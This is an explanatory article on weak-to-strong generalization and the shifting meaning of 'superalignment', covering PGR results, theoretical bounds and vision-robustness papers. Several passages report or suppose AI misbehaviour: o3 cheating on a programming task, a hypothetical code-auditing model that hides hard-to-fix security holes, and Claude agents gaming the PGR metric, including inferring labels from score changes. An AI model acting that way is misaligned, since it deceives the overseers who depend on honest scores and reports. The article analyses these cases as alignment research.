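The authors concluded that plain fine-tuning on human-level supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models, and that solving superalignment would take "qualitatively new techniques". They did not treat their positive results as a partial solution.

### Why accuracy might matter for alignment

Burns and colleagues measured how well a model plays chess because they thought such scores were relevant to alignment. Some capabilities are useful for alignment, above all the ability to judge whether an output is safe, honest or what the user asked for. They expected a strong model to have this ability already. If weak labels can bring out chess skill that the supervisor lacks, perhaps labels from people can bring out judgement that people lack.

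"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists four judgements that it would be useful to elicit from a superhuman model: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether the model has followed an instruction, and whether a piece of code has security holes or backdoors. If a model made these judgements reliably enough, researchers could use it as a reward model, and its judgements would be used as contractors' preferences were in training InstructGPT. If it were less reliable, people could still ask it individual questions and use the answers in their own research.

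A companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, gives the example of training a model on questions people can answer, in the hope that it learns to tell the truth on harder questions that they can't. The aim is to match the result that training on correct labels would have given, which is why the experiment uses the strong ceiling as its target.

The argument also relies on a particular reading of "intent". In the announcement, Burns and colleagues ask whether the strong model will generalise according to the supervisor's "underlying intent". A small classifier has no intentions of its own, so in the experiment "intent" can only mean the task the researchers trained it for, and success means giving the correct label. Accuracy therefore stands in for the human intent that OpenAI asked about. This works for a science quiz, but it is less convincing when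 a person gives a vague or badly considered instruction, because there is no answer key for what they meant.

Another result supports the idea that the students already had much of the knowledge they needed. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers gave models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt without fine-tuning them. The largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as models fine-tuned on correct labels.

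The second result comes from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models. After the models were fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, new probes trained on correct labels averaged 78%, while full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. This fits elicitation well and is hard to explain if the student was only learning to copy its supervisor.

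One serious difficulty with the argument is that reward modelling, the task most like the intended use, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

The other difficulty is that a model can judge correctly and still behave badly, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's programming task. Four of the 22 language tasks come from a collection of ethics questions (in one, the model judges whether an excuse is reasonable), and a model could answer them all correctly and then deceive its users. An accurate judge would help only if researchers could train another model against it without that model learning to exploit its remaining mistakes. Burns and colleagues left this step to future work.

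### When the effect occurs

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes can matter as much as their number. Burns and colleagues tried adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so they tend to cancel out over many examples. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence of elicitation when the errors are close to random.

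Theoretical work since then has made the role of disagreement more precise. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a bound of the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

The *misfit* is the average disagreement between student and supervisor, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. If $\epsilon$ is 0.15 instead, the bound rises to 0.35, which is above the supervisor's error and so no longer guarantees improvement.

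Disagreement is therefore useful only when $\epsilon$ is small, which happens when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Roughly, the student should keep what those supervisors have in common and drop what is particular to its own supervisor. Xu and colleagues give a simple regression example in which making the student large enough removes $\epsilon$ while some misfit remains. In their analysis, confident predictions also help, which may partly explain why the confidence loss works.

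A student that always gives the same answers as its supervisor has the same accuracy, so it cannot improve on the supervisor. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, show that a student with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the weak labels ends up at the supervisor's level, as Burns and colleagues had expected. More data can therefore make the result worse if it only helps the student copy the supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* reaches a related conclusion for regression. In its framework, plain training on weak labels does not converge on the right function, because the strong model's original data and the weak labels are both biased.

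*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple network that supervises a slightly more complex one, the student. When data is plentiful, the student corrects some of the supervisor's labels early in training, but can lose this gain if it trains for too long. When data is scarce, the student overfits, and whether this does any harm depends on how much data there is.

Other results concern the student's pre-training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two open language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had saved copies at many points during the original training. They fine-tuned 154 copies of Pythia and 317 of OLMo on labels from smaller supervisor models, using data about which replies are helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia essentially failed to outperform their supervisor.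 Later copies did better, until the results levelled off and began to fluctuate.

Their mathematical explanation treats the concept to be learned as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. A model that starts at random overlaps with the right direction by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is close to zero when $d$ is large. In their setting, a strong model that starts this way fails even with correct labels. Pre-training starts the model close enough to the right direction for fine-tuning to bring it closer, up to a limit that depends partly on the supervisor's errors. The theory represents pre-training by a method that finds the direction in which the data varies most, which is much simpler than how a language model learns.

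Yao and colleagues call pre-training essential to the effect. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the networks that Oh and colleagues studied were not pre-trained, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can arise without pre-training in certain settings. They also report that students do better when a linear probe can easily read the concept from the pre-trained model. But their students were linear classifiers attached to a frozen model, so this result is unsurprising.

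Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model elicitation mathematically. Their strong model initially represents a small region that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. They prove that it can learn the direction from a weak model's labels, and that the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the region, not the size of the whole space. It also keeps most of its ability on other tasks if enough of its network is devoted to them.

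In this picture, elicitation and teaching overlap, because prior knowledge narrows the search and the weak labels complete it. However, the proof guarantees only that the student's error about the target direction falls to roughly the supervisor's own level of error, so it explains how a student can learn efficiently from a weak supervisor better than it explains how the student could surpass one.

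Researchers still use PGR to compare methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total across all agents, and reached 0.97. The agents could score each attempt, so they had far more chances to find a method that suited this test than a real supervisor would. Anthropic's technical post reports that the agents sometimes gamed the measure in unexpected ways, and stresses that agents need tests they can improve on without overfitting. The full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production".

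## The narrower meaning: passing capabilities or robustness between models

Burns and colleagues presented their experiment, in which a small model supervises a large one, as an analogy for superalignment. Some later researchers use the word for this kind of training itself. Some of their definitions omit human values but still involve a superhuman model. The usage furthest from OpenAI's omits both and applies the word to a stage of training.

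### Learning from noisy labels

Huang, Wang and colleagues stay closest to the conventional sense in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, a position paper from December 2024. They begin by asking how to keep superhuman models safe, reliable and aligned with human values, which is close to OpenAI's question. In a footnote they credit OpenAI with introducing the word and promise to state what it "exactly means".

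The paper then defines superalignment as designing "effective and efficient alignment algorithms to learn from noisy-labeled data" in a scalable way. The definition applies when a task is very complex for human experts to label and the model is stronger than they are.

A noisy label is one that may be wrong. Ordinary training treats every label as correct, and Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for a superhuman model. One of their examples of ordinary training is direct preference optimisation, a common way to learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. For each comparison, it tries to make the following quantity small:

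$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the difference. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. As with a reward model, the formula does not allow for an expert who preferred the wrong answer.

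The formula is also the same whether the expert compared the honesty of two answers or the quality of two proofs, and the definition does not mention values. Suppose a model learns from radiologists' labels, some of them wrong, and ends up reading X-rays better than radiologists do. A better method for learning from such labels seems to satisfy the definition, even though the model's only task is to identify which scans show a tumour.

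The term "alignment algorithms" could be read as including values, since Huang and colleagues describe alignment data as carrying safety concerns, social norms and ethical concerns. They also keep more of OpenAI's programme than their definition suggests, including automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings.

The position paper proposes a framework and does not test a method, so there is no score to compare with the definition. In the framework, one model (the attacker) writes queries meant to expose the weaknesses of another (the learner), and a third (the critic) comments on the learner's answers. The learner improves from these comments, and human experts supervise only a small proportion of cases.

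### Image classifiers

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is further from OpenAI's question. Its abstract describes superalignment as researchers' search for ways of "evaluating and optimizing" the near-superhuman abilities of language models. Optimising an ability means improving it, so this wording makes capability research part of superalignment. The introduction instead gives the aim as aligning superhuman models in a way that "maximizes their learning from human input". Neither description mentions intent or values.

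The experiments used weaker image classifiers to teach stronger ones. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In the version closest to Burns and colleagues' experiment, the student was trained only on the teacher's outputs, without the correct labels.

A teacher called ShuffleNet-V1 classified 72.40% of the test pictures correctly. Its student, ResNet32×4, reached 78.48%, and the same network reached 79.90% when it learned from correct labels. The paper's tables give accuracies, and Burns and colleagues' formula turns these into a PGR:

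$$\text{PGR} = \frac{78.48 - 72.40}{79.90 - 72.40} = \frac{6.08}{7.50} \approx 0.81$$

The same calculation for all five pairs in this test gives:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student taught only by the teacher | Student taught with correct labels | PGR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 72.40% | ResNet32×4 | 78.48% | 79.90% | 0.81 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 72.40% | WRN-40-2 | 76.66% | 77.20% | 0.89 |
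| MobileNet-V2 | 66.85% | VGG13 | 72.93% | 75.26% | 0.72 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 66.85% | ResNet50 | 74.67% | 80.43% | 0.58 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 74.44% | ResNet32×4 | 79.04% | 79.90% | 0.84 |

Every student clearly outperformed its teacher, but most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation. With that alone, ResNet32×4 reached 77.92% accuracy when taught by ShuffleNet-V1, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.74.

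The new method, which accounts for the rest, is a variation on Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. Their loss mixes the teacher's answer with the student's own in a proportion that the researchers choose. Guo and colleagues calculate the proportion separately for each picture $x$:

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

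As before, CE is the cross-entropy penalty and $f(x)$ is the student's set of probabilities. The student's top answer is $\hat f(x)$ and the teacher's is $\hat f_w(x)$. The student's own answer gets the weight $\beta(x)$, and the teacher's output gets the rest. This weighting is meant to make the student rely on itself when it is confident.

The published formula seems to do the opposite. Suppose the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, and the teacher says "dog". The formula simplifies to 0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05), so $\beta$ is about 0.05 and the student learns almost entirely from the teacher. If the student and teacher agree, $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula may contain a misprint, and the code that Guo and colleagues released should show which rule they used.

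The paper's abstract also claims better results than fine-tuning the strong model on the whole dataset. This holds only when the student receives correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs. ResNet32×4, with ShuffleNet-V1 as its teacher, then reaches 80.99%, just over one percentage point more than with correct labels alone. Every student in the table does worse when trained on the teacher's outputs alone than when trained on correct labels.

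These tests measure whether the student puts pictures in the right category, not whether it has any human value. Its score would be the same if its owner planned to use it to do harm. The student also isn't superhuman in the sense that makes supervision difficult. Guo and colleagues note that neural networks had outperformed people by 2015 at classifying ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. But people can still tell what is in the pictures, which is why there is an answer key.

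In another test, the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the CIFAR labels, for example by labelling trucks as automobiles. This made the labels noisy, as Huang and colleagues' definition requires, but anyone could have corrected them.

### Adversarial robustness

*Robust SuperAlignment* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "superalignment" to name the remedy rather than the problem. It describes superalignment as a method that "employs the so-called weak-to-strong generalization paradigm", in which a weak model's supervision gives a strong model knowledge that it can generalise. The paper addresses the concern that reliable human labels may become scarce, so that models stop improving. OpenAI's concern was almost the reverse, that models would become too capable for people to supervise.

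Dong and colleagues work with vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, and what they pass from the weak model to the strong one is *adversarial robustness*. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may go. If $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value in the picture, the limit is

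$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

An automated attack then searches within this limit for a change that makes the model answer wrongly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures the model still gets right after the attack. *Clean accuracy* is the share it gets right when the pictures are unaltered.

Dong and colleagues report that ordinary weak-to-strong training works for clean pictures but typically fails to pass on robustness, because altered pictures are normally missing from the training. Their method aims to bring out robustness in the strong model without labels, including on tasks it was not specifically trained for.

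The weak model is an unreliable guide, so the method uses "alignment re-weighting" and "source guidance refinement". In general, re-weighting means counting some training examples more than others, so that the student learns less from doubtful guidance. Refinement means improving the guidance before the student learns from it, for example by correcting a weak model's output on an altered picture.

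A simple form of re-weighting appears in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, a June 2024 paper on language models by Yue Guo and Yi Yang. They ask the weak model several versions of the same question and trust an answer more if it comes up often. In their example, five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. If $p(a)$ is the share of the replies that give answer $a$, the weight of that answer is

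$$w(a) = \frac{e^{p(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{p(b)/T}}$$

where the sum covers all the different answers and $T$ is 0.2. The answers 5% and 10% each get a weight of about 0.42, and 2% gets about 0.16, so a training example with either of the commoner answers counts about 2.7 times as much. This helps when a weak model's mistakes are scattered. A mistake that it makes every time would look perfectly reliable.

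*Text as Partial Constraint* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives some robustness figures, comparing its own method with one it lists as "Robust SuperAlignment (Adv-W2S)". Its reference for that method leads to a paper other than Dong and colleagues', so only the name connects the method to their work.

The baseline is CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified 74.90% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but 0.00% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Adv-W2S scored 75.84% on clean pictures and 58.30% under attack. On average across 14 other datasets, the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 73.08% to 0.01%, and Adv-W2S's from 68.75% to 48.38%. Adv-W2S was therefore about four points less accurate than CLIP on clean pictures from those datasets, which seems a small loss for the added robustness.

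These numbers show that the resulting model is fairly robust, but not how much of its robustness came from weak-to-strong training. To calculate a PGR for robustness, we would also need the robust accuracy of the weak teacher and of the same strong model trained on correct labels.

Robustness is relevant to safety because someone might alter a road sign to make a self-driving car misread it. But robustness also makes a system more reliable at whatever its owner built it to do. A robust camera system built to pick dissidents out of a crowd would be harder to fool and more dangerous.

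### How an analogy became a name

None of these papers argues that "superalignment" should mean something new, so the reasons for the change can only be inferred from how researchers use the word. Several reasons probably contributed together.

The simplest explanation for the narrower meaning is that people shorten things. Guo and colleagues' introduction describes Burns and colleagues' work as "an intriguing analogy" for supervising superhuman models. Later in the introduction, Guo and colleagues say they are investigating "vision superalignment", a phrase that leaves out the analogy. It is also the title of both the paper and its methods section.

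Dong and colleagues go further, writing that altered pictures are normally missing from "the superalignment stage", which makes superalignment a part of training that a researcher can complete. By 2026, Yu and colleagues could list "Robust SuperAlignment" among the methods they wanted to outperform, and describe it as "weak-to-strong robustness transfer". Through these small changes, the name of an unsolved problem came to be used for a method whose results can be compared with those of others.

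Guo and Yang state the relationship more carefully. They call superalignment "a case of weak-to-strong generalization", which, like Burns and colleagues' "special case", allows for weak-to-strong experiments that are not superalignment. One of Guo and Yang's own tests was such an experiment. It used grade-school maths problems, of which the weak supervisor, Llama2-7B, answered 5.8% correctly. Their best student managed only 12.6%, even after training on correct answers, and people can easily supervise a model at that level.

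### The score that researchers have

Accuracy is much easier to measure than whether a model follows human intent. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 labelled test images, but no comparable test set exists for what people want from a superhuman system. Researchers may therefore define superalignment in terms of values but measure something else. Zhou and colleagues, for example, define it as alignment with human values and intentions, then study how well several capabilities pass from a weak model to a strong one.

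Guo and Yang also score accuracy and PGR. Their four datasets cover common sense, general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday ethics. The ethics dataset is closest to human values, and it produced some of their worst results. Llama2-7B, the supervisor, judged 79.0% of the cases correctly. Llama3-8B, the student, reached 86.5% when trained on correct labels but only 60.5% with plain training on the supervisor's labels, a PGR of about −2.4. On general knowledge, the same pair had a PGR of about 0.22.

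Guo and Yang then removed the half of the questions on which the supervisor's answers varied most. The ethics score rose to 80.9%, slightly above the supervisor's. This is a good result for the method, but the score measures how well the model judges, not how well it behaves.

"Weak" and "strong" can also be loose descriptions. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on ethics, the supervisor scored 89.4%, while the student reached only 86.5% even when trained on correct labels. The supposedly strong model was weaker on this task, so PGR was meaningless.

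A single method can apply to both alignment and ordinary classification, so it is easy to use one name for both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* presents a method called RAVEN and tests it on classifying images, classifying text and learning people's preferences. A distribution shift occurs when a model is used on cases that differ systematically from those it was trained on, such as drawings when it was trained on photographs. Under such shifts, plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its supervisors.

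RAVEN learns how much weight to give each of several weak models while it trains the strong one, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on shifted data. Distribution shift is a serious concern for superalignment too, but a better score on unfamiliar images shows only that the model handles images better. Only the preference task concerns what people want, and the overall figure does not show how much of the improvement came from that task.

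### "Alignment" in vision research

Guo and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both work in fields where "alignment" already has the matching sense. Yu and colleagues' method gives a particularly clear example. They start with several captions of the same picture, which agree on the main content but differ in their details. One caption might mention a dog on some grass, and another a brown terrier chasing a ball. Each caption becomes a list of numbers $t_k$ of length 1, and so does the picture, $v$. The researchers add the captions' lists and rescale the sum to length 1, which gives a *core*, $c$:

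$$c = \frac{\sum_k t_k}{\left\|\sum_k t_k\right\|}$$

The alignment between the picture and the core is $v^\top c$, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training increases this number for a picture and its own captions relative to other captions, and discourages matches between the picture and details that appear in only one caption.

Other phrases in these papers have the same sense. Dong and colleagues write of "aligning knowledge" between the strong and weak models, and Guo and colleagues describe the student as becoming aligned with the teacher's correct classifications. Someone used to this vocabulary could easily take "superalignment" to mean matching that involves a very strong model.

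This would explain why the two clearest examples of the transfer sense come from work on images, though two papers are very little evidence and it may be a coincidence. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* is about a similar problem. Its method, class prototype learning, trains CLIP to form a more representative description of each category from weak supervision. The title uses the more exact term, "weak-to-strong generalization", so researchers in this field can evidently describe such work without calling it superalignment.

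### Loose restatements

Definitions also change as researchers paraphrase them. For example, Guo and Yang describe alignment as making language models behave according to human intentions and values, but in the next sentence they state the aim of aligning superhuman models with "human knowledge". They do not comment on the difference and may not have intended one. But "knowledge" fits their experiments better than "values", because the experiments measure whether the student gives correct answers.

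Yao and colleagues' 2025 paper on f-divergence changes a different part of the definition by adding "weaker AI models" to the possible supervisors. The laboratory experiment then differs from superalignment only in that its student isn't required to be superhuman, and even that difference disappears if another author describes any large language model as superhuman.

Replacing values with knowledge in the definition of superalignment changes what counts as success, while adding AI supervisors can leave the goal the same but changes which experiments count as work on superalignment. The second change is easier to defend because a person might reasonably use a trusted AI model to supervise a more capable one, though they would still need a reason to trust the supervising model.

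Standard alignment methods use data produced by people, which could limit an aligned model to human-level capability. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, calls overcoming this limit the superalignment problem. In this sense, the goal is a model that surpasses people. OpenAI assumed that such models would arrive anyway and asked how to make them follow human intent.

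These concerns are connected, because poor supervision can both hold a model back and fail to control it. But a method might remove the limit on capability and leave people with a more powerful system that they still cannot supervise. That would solve the problem as Somerstep and colleagues state it, while making OpenAI's problem more urgent.

The change in meaning is far from universal, and later papers do not always use the word more loosely than earlier ones. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, for example, Shi, Cheng and colleagues describe aligning powerful models on tasks that people cannot evaluate as the central problem of superalignment, and treat weak-to-strong generalisation as one way of addressing it. They want the strong model not only to be more accurate but also to act on its weak supervisors' intentions, without unsafe behaviour such as deception.

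### What the narrow use has in its favour

Most researchers who use "superalignment" in the transfer sense give the limits of human supervision as a reason for their work. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* mentions reducing the workload on human supervisors, and Dong and colleagues doubt that people can keep providing reliable labels. Someone who believes that weak-to-strong training will eventually help people supervise superhuman models has an understandable reason to call this work superalignment, so it would be unfair to dismiss the transfer sense as a marketing trick.

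Guo and Yang make the most concrete connection by suggesting that their method could be applied to human annotators, since it needs only a supervisor's answers and no access to a model's internal workings. Researchers could ask a person the same question in several forms and give less weight to answers that keep changing. This would be easy to try, but it would help least with questions that people consistently get wrong, and there might be many of those when the model is superhuman.

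Technical terms also often change meaning, usually without causing trouble. For example, one measure in Yu and colleagues' paper is "object hallucination", which means that a model mentions things that are not in the picture. Hallucination is a much broader subject in medicine, but doctors reading the paper are unlikely to confuse the two meanings.

The two meanings of "superalignment" are harder to tell apart because both belong to the same field. The papers cite the same experiment by Burns and colleagues and often open with a similar paragraph about superhuman models. The title *Robust SuperAlignment* could easily describe research on keeping a superintelligence under control while someone tries to corrupt it, but the paper is about pictures with slightly altered colours.

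*Generalizing Trust* also studies whether adversarial robustness passes from a weak language model to a strong one, along with fairness, privacy and performance on unfamiliar data, but it uses a more specific name, "weak-to-strong trustworthiness". Fairness and both kinds of robustness improved significantly when the researchers encouraged them while training both models, but privacy did not carry over. The separate name makes it easy to report that one property passed to the stronger model and another did not. "Superalignment" would have obscured the difference, because it suggests a single thing that either works or fails.

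In *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Park, Song and colleagues want to reuse what a weaker model has learned because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Saving money is a sensible goal, but it is unrelated to whether people can judge a model's answers. Although "weak-to-strong generalisation" is a more specific term than "superalignment", its meaning may be drifting in the same way, with the original concern about human supervision becoming optional.

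Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers use each sense of "superalignment". The papers discussed here show that the transfer sense was still in use in July 2026, when Yu and colleagues' paper appeared, but they are too few to estimate how common it is or whether it is spreading.

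## Judging what a weak-to-strong result shows about aligning superhuman systems

A result in the transfer sense may still be evidence about how to align superhuman models. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the other, so the strength of that evidence depends on the experiment.

### Success in one sense without the other

Suppose a small model judges whether pieces of code contain security holes, and is right 70% of the time. A strong student trained on its labels is right 95% of the time, the same as when it trains on correct labels, so its PGR is 1. A company then asks the student to report every hole in its software. Elsewhere in its training, the student earned higher rewards when people could fix its findings quickly, so it leaves out holes that would take months to repair. It recognises these holes, and they are the ones users most need to know about. Its PGR is still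 1, because the test only covers whether it can tell safe code from unsafe code.

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that designs drugs by methods no chemist can follow. The system learned chemistry from experiments, not from a weaker model. It does what its users intend, warns them about side effects they had not thought to ask about, and stops when they tell it to. This would be superalignment in the conventional sense, even though no skill has passed from a weaker model to a stronger one and PGR can't be calculated without a weak supervisor.

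A high PGR could still be evidence about superalignment, but a researcher who treats it that way has to argue that the small model's mistakes are like a human supervisor's, and that the student's knowledge was about as hard to bring out as a superhuman model's would be. The score also has to measure something that matters for alignment, and the result has to hold up on unfamiliar inputs and when researchers train another model against the student.

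Burns and colleagues claim only that their experiment removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem, not that it meets all these conditions. In the earlier experiments, people supervised models that posed none of the difficulties of superhuman ones. The newer experiment needs no human participants and works with any pair of models on any task with known answers. Researchers can therefore find out within days that a method fails, which is useful because the superhuman systems they are worried about do not exist yet.

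### Whether models make human-like mistakes

People write most of the text that language models learn from, so a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then label its training examples, it may learn to give the answers they would give, mistakes included, even when it could give correct ones. The strong students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the larger students repeated their supervisor's mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. If superhuman models instead repeat human mistakes more often as they get larger, the experiment makes the problem look easier than it is.

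Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of this worry by putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell almost to zero, even with the confidence loss, although a few tasks still showed some real improvement.

A superhuman model would have to work out what its supervisor thinks, which is harder than reading the supervisor's answer, so these scores don't predict how it would perform. But the confidence loss, which had been the best method on these tasks, lost nearly all its benefit once the supervisor's answers were easy to copy.

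A less extreme test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it processed science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, even though the prompt didn't contain them. The student did little better than its supervisor.

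Students also learned to copy mistakes much faster when the mistakes followed an obvious pattern, as when the researchers mislabelled the longest questions. People could easily produce that pattern, since they may well judge long outputs less carefully than short ones.

To address this difference, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise a strong model to see whether the results look similar, though they did not run that check. Researchers could also train the student on a large amount of the small model's writing before the experiment. The student would then be in roughly the same position as a superhuman model trained on a great deal of human writing, so any improvement over its supervisor would be more convincing.

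### Whether the student had already seen the answers

Many of the answers in the experiment were probably in the strong student's original training data. One of the language tasks consists of simple science questions, and the web is full of similar questions that people have answered well. The weak supervisor may only have had to bring out something the student had already learned. A superhuman model's training data cannot contain answers that no person could write, and what the model knows beyond human level may be harder to bring out.

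Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*. They note that something similar may have happened in reward modelling, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies in the conversations the student first trained on.

Their image experiment with AlexNet was a check on leakage. The students were two DINO models, which had originally learned from pictures without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures, and the researchers used these labels to train a simple classifier on top of each model. Both students still outperformed AlexNet on other pictures. Since their original training included no category names, the weak labels must have brought out knowledge that was only implicit.

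This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the whole effect. It is less clear how far the result extends to superhuman knowledge. People can name everything in those pictures, and a model trained on enough pictures of dogs and trucks has probably already learned to tell them apart without labels.

Yao and colleagues' 2026 paper on pre-training proves that training on weak labels pulls the student towards the right concept, but the proof applies only if the original training has already brought the student close to it. For the three types of network the paper works out, the student must start within 0.6° to 6.1° of the correct direction, depending on the type, for the guarantee to hold. In simulations the range was much larger, up to about 50°. For a concept such as "a plan that people would approve of if they understood it", nobody knows whether a superhuman model would start at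 5° or at 85°.

### What weak labels cannot correct

Even if the strong model already has the right concept, training on weak labels may not be a good way to bring it out. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the personas in which it might answer. In their framework, the weak model has the right persona but gets facts wrong, while the strong model has the facts but normally uses other personas. Aligning the strong model means shifting it to the right persona without damaging its knowledge.

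Their example is a model that should talk like a pirate. When they asked Falcon-7B, the weak model, who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in fluent pirate speech but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers like this one and asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The original GPT-3.5 had offered "conduct" and "construct", but the fine-tuned model greeted the user in pirate speech, promised to help and gave no rhymes. It had learned the style its trainers wanted but lost some of its skill. This is the opposite of what happened with the student that found security holes and hid them.

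Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the strong model's expected error after such training is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{strong}}^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{weak}}^2$ measures how far the weak labels are systematically off target, and $\epsilon_{\text{strong}}^2$ measures the same for the original strong model. $\eta$ is how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour. (The full bound has one more term, which is never negative.) Suppose both measures are 0.04. With $\eta = 0$, the model follows the weak labels and the bound is 0.04. The bound is lowest at $\eta = 1$, where it is 0.02.

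Their remedy is *refinement*. They put some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, have the strong model answer the training questions again, and fine-tune it on the new answers. With pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in character and named Paul Newman. The examples show the model which persona to use, and it supplies the facts from its own knowledge.

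Refinement has limits too. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep and colleagues show that for any given question, the share of new labels that come from concept $k$ is

$$\hat q(k) = \sum_{k'} q(k')\,P(k \mid k')$$

where $q(k')$ is the share that should come from concept $k'$, and $P(k \mid k')$ is the chance that the model settles on $k$ when the examples illustrate $k'$. Suppose every answer should come from the pirate, and the model infers this correctly 90% of the time. Then 10% of the new labels come from some other persona. Collecting more labels in the same way does not help, because 10% of those will be wrong as well.

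The same researchers devise a procedure that avoids this error, but they call it idealised and doubt it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They also tried the practical methods on school maths problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak labels alone, and refined labels gave worse results than answers from a capable model.

These proofs do not contradict the 2023 results, since a student can beat its supervisor and still never reach the ceiling. They rely on simplified models of language, and Somerstep and colleagues contrast their conclusions with other theories in which plain training on weak labels brings substantial gains. But the proofs do challenge the hope that more weak labels will eventually be as good as correct ones. A remaining error of 10% might be acceptable in a model imitating a pirate, but much less so in a system whose instructions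 include not harming people.

### Whether the score measures something relevant

One argument is that some skills, such as judging whether a statement is honest, are useful for alignment. This argument supports a weak-to-strong result only if the test covers such a skill and the student learned it from the weak supervisor, and a high PGR does not guarantee either condition.

In the Anthropic project where Claude agents searched for better training methods, some agents found ways to score well without weak supervision. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes agents changing their answer to a single question and using the rise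 or fall in PGR to work out the correct label.

Anthropic disqualified these entries, but it is worrying that the score looked legitimate. Wen and colleagues also found that some methods that relied on quirks of the maths and coding data did well on the held-out test sets, which were meant to be harder or less familiar. They recommend testing any new method on entirely different datasets.

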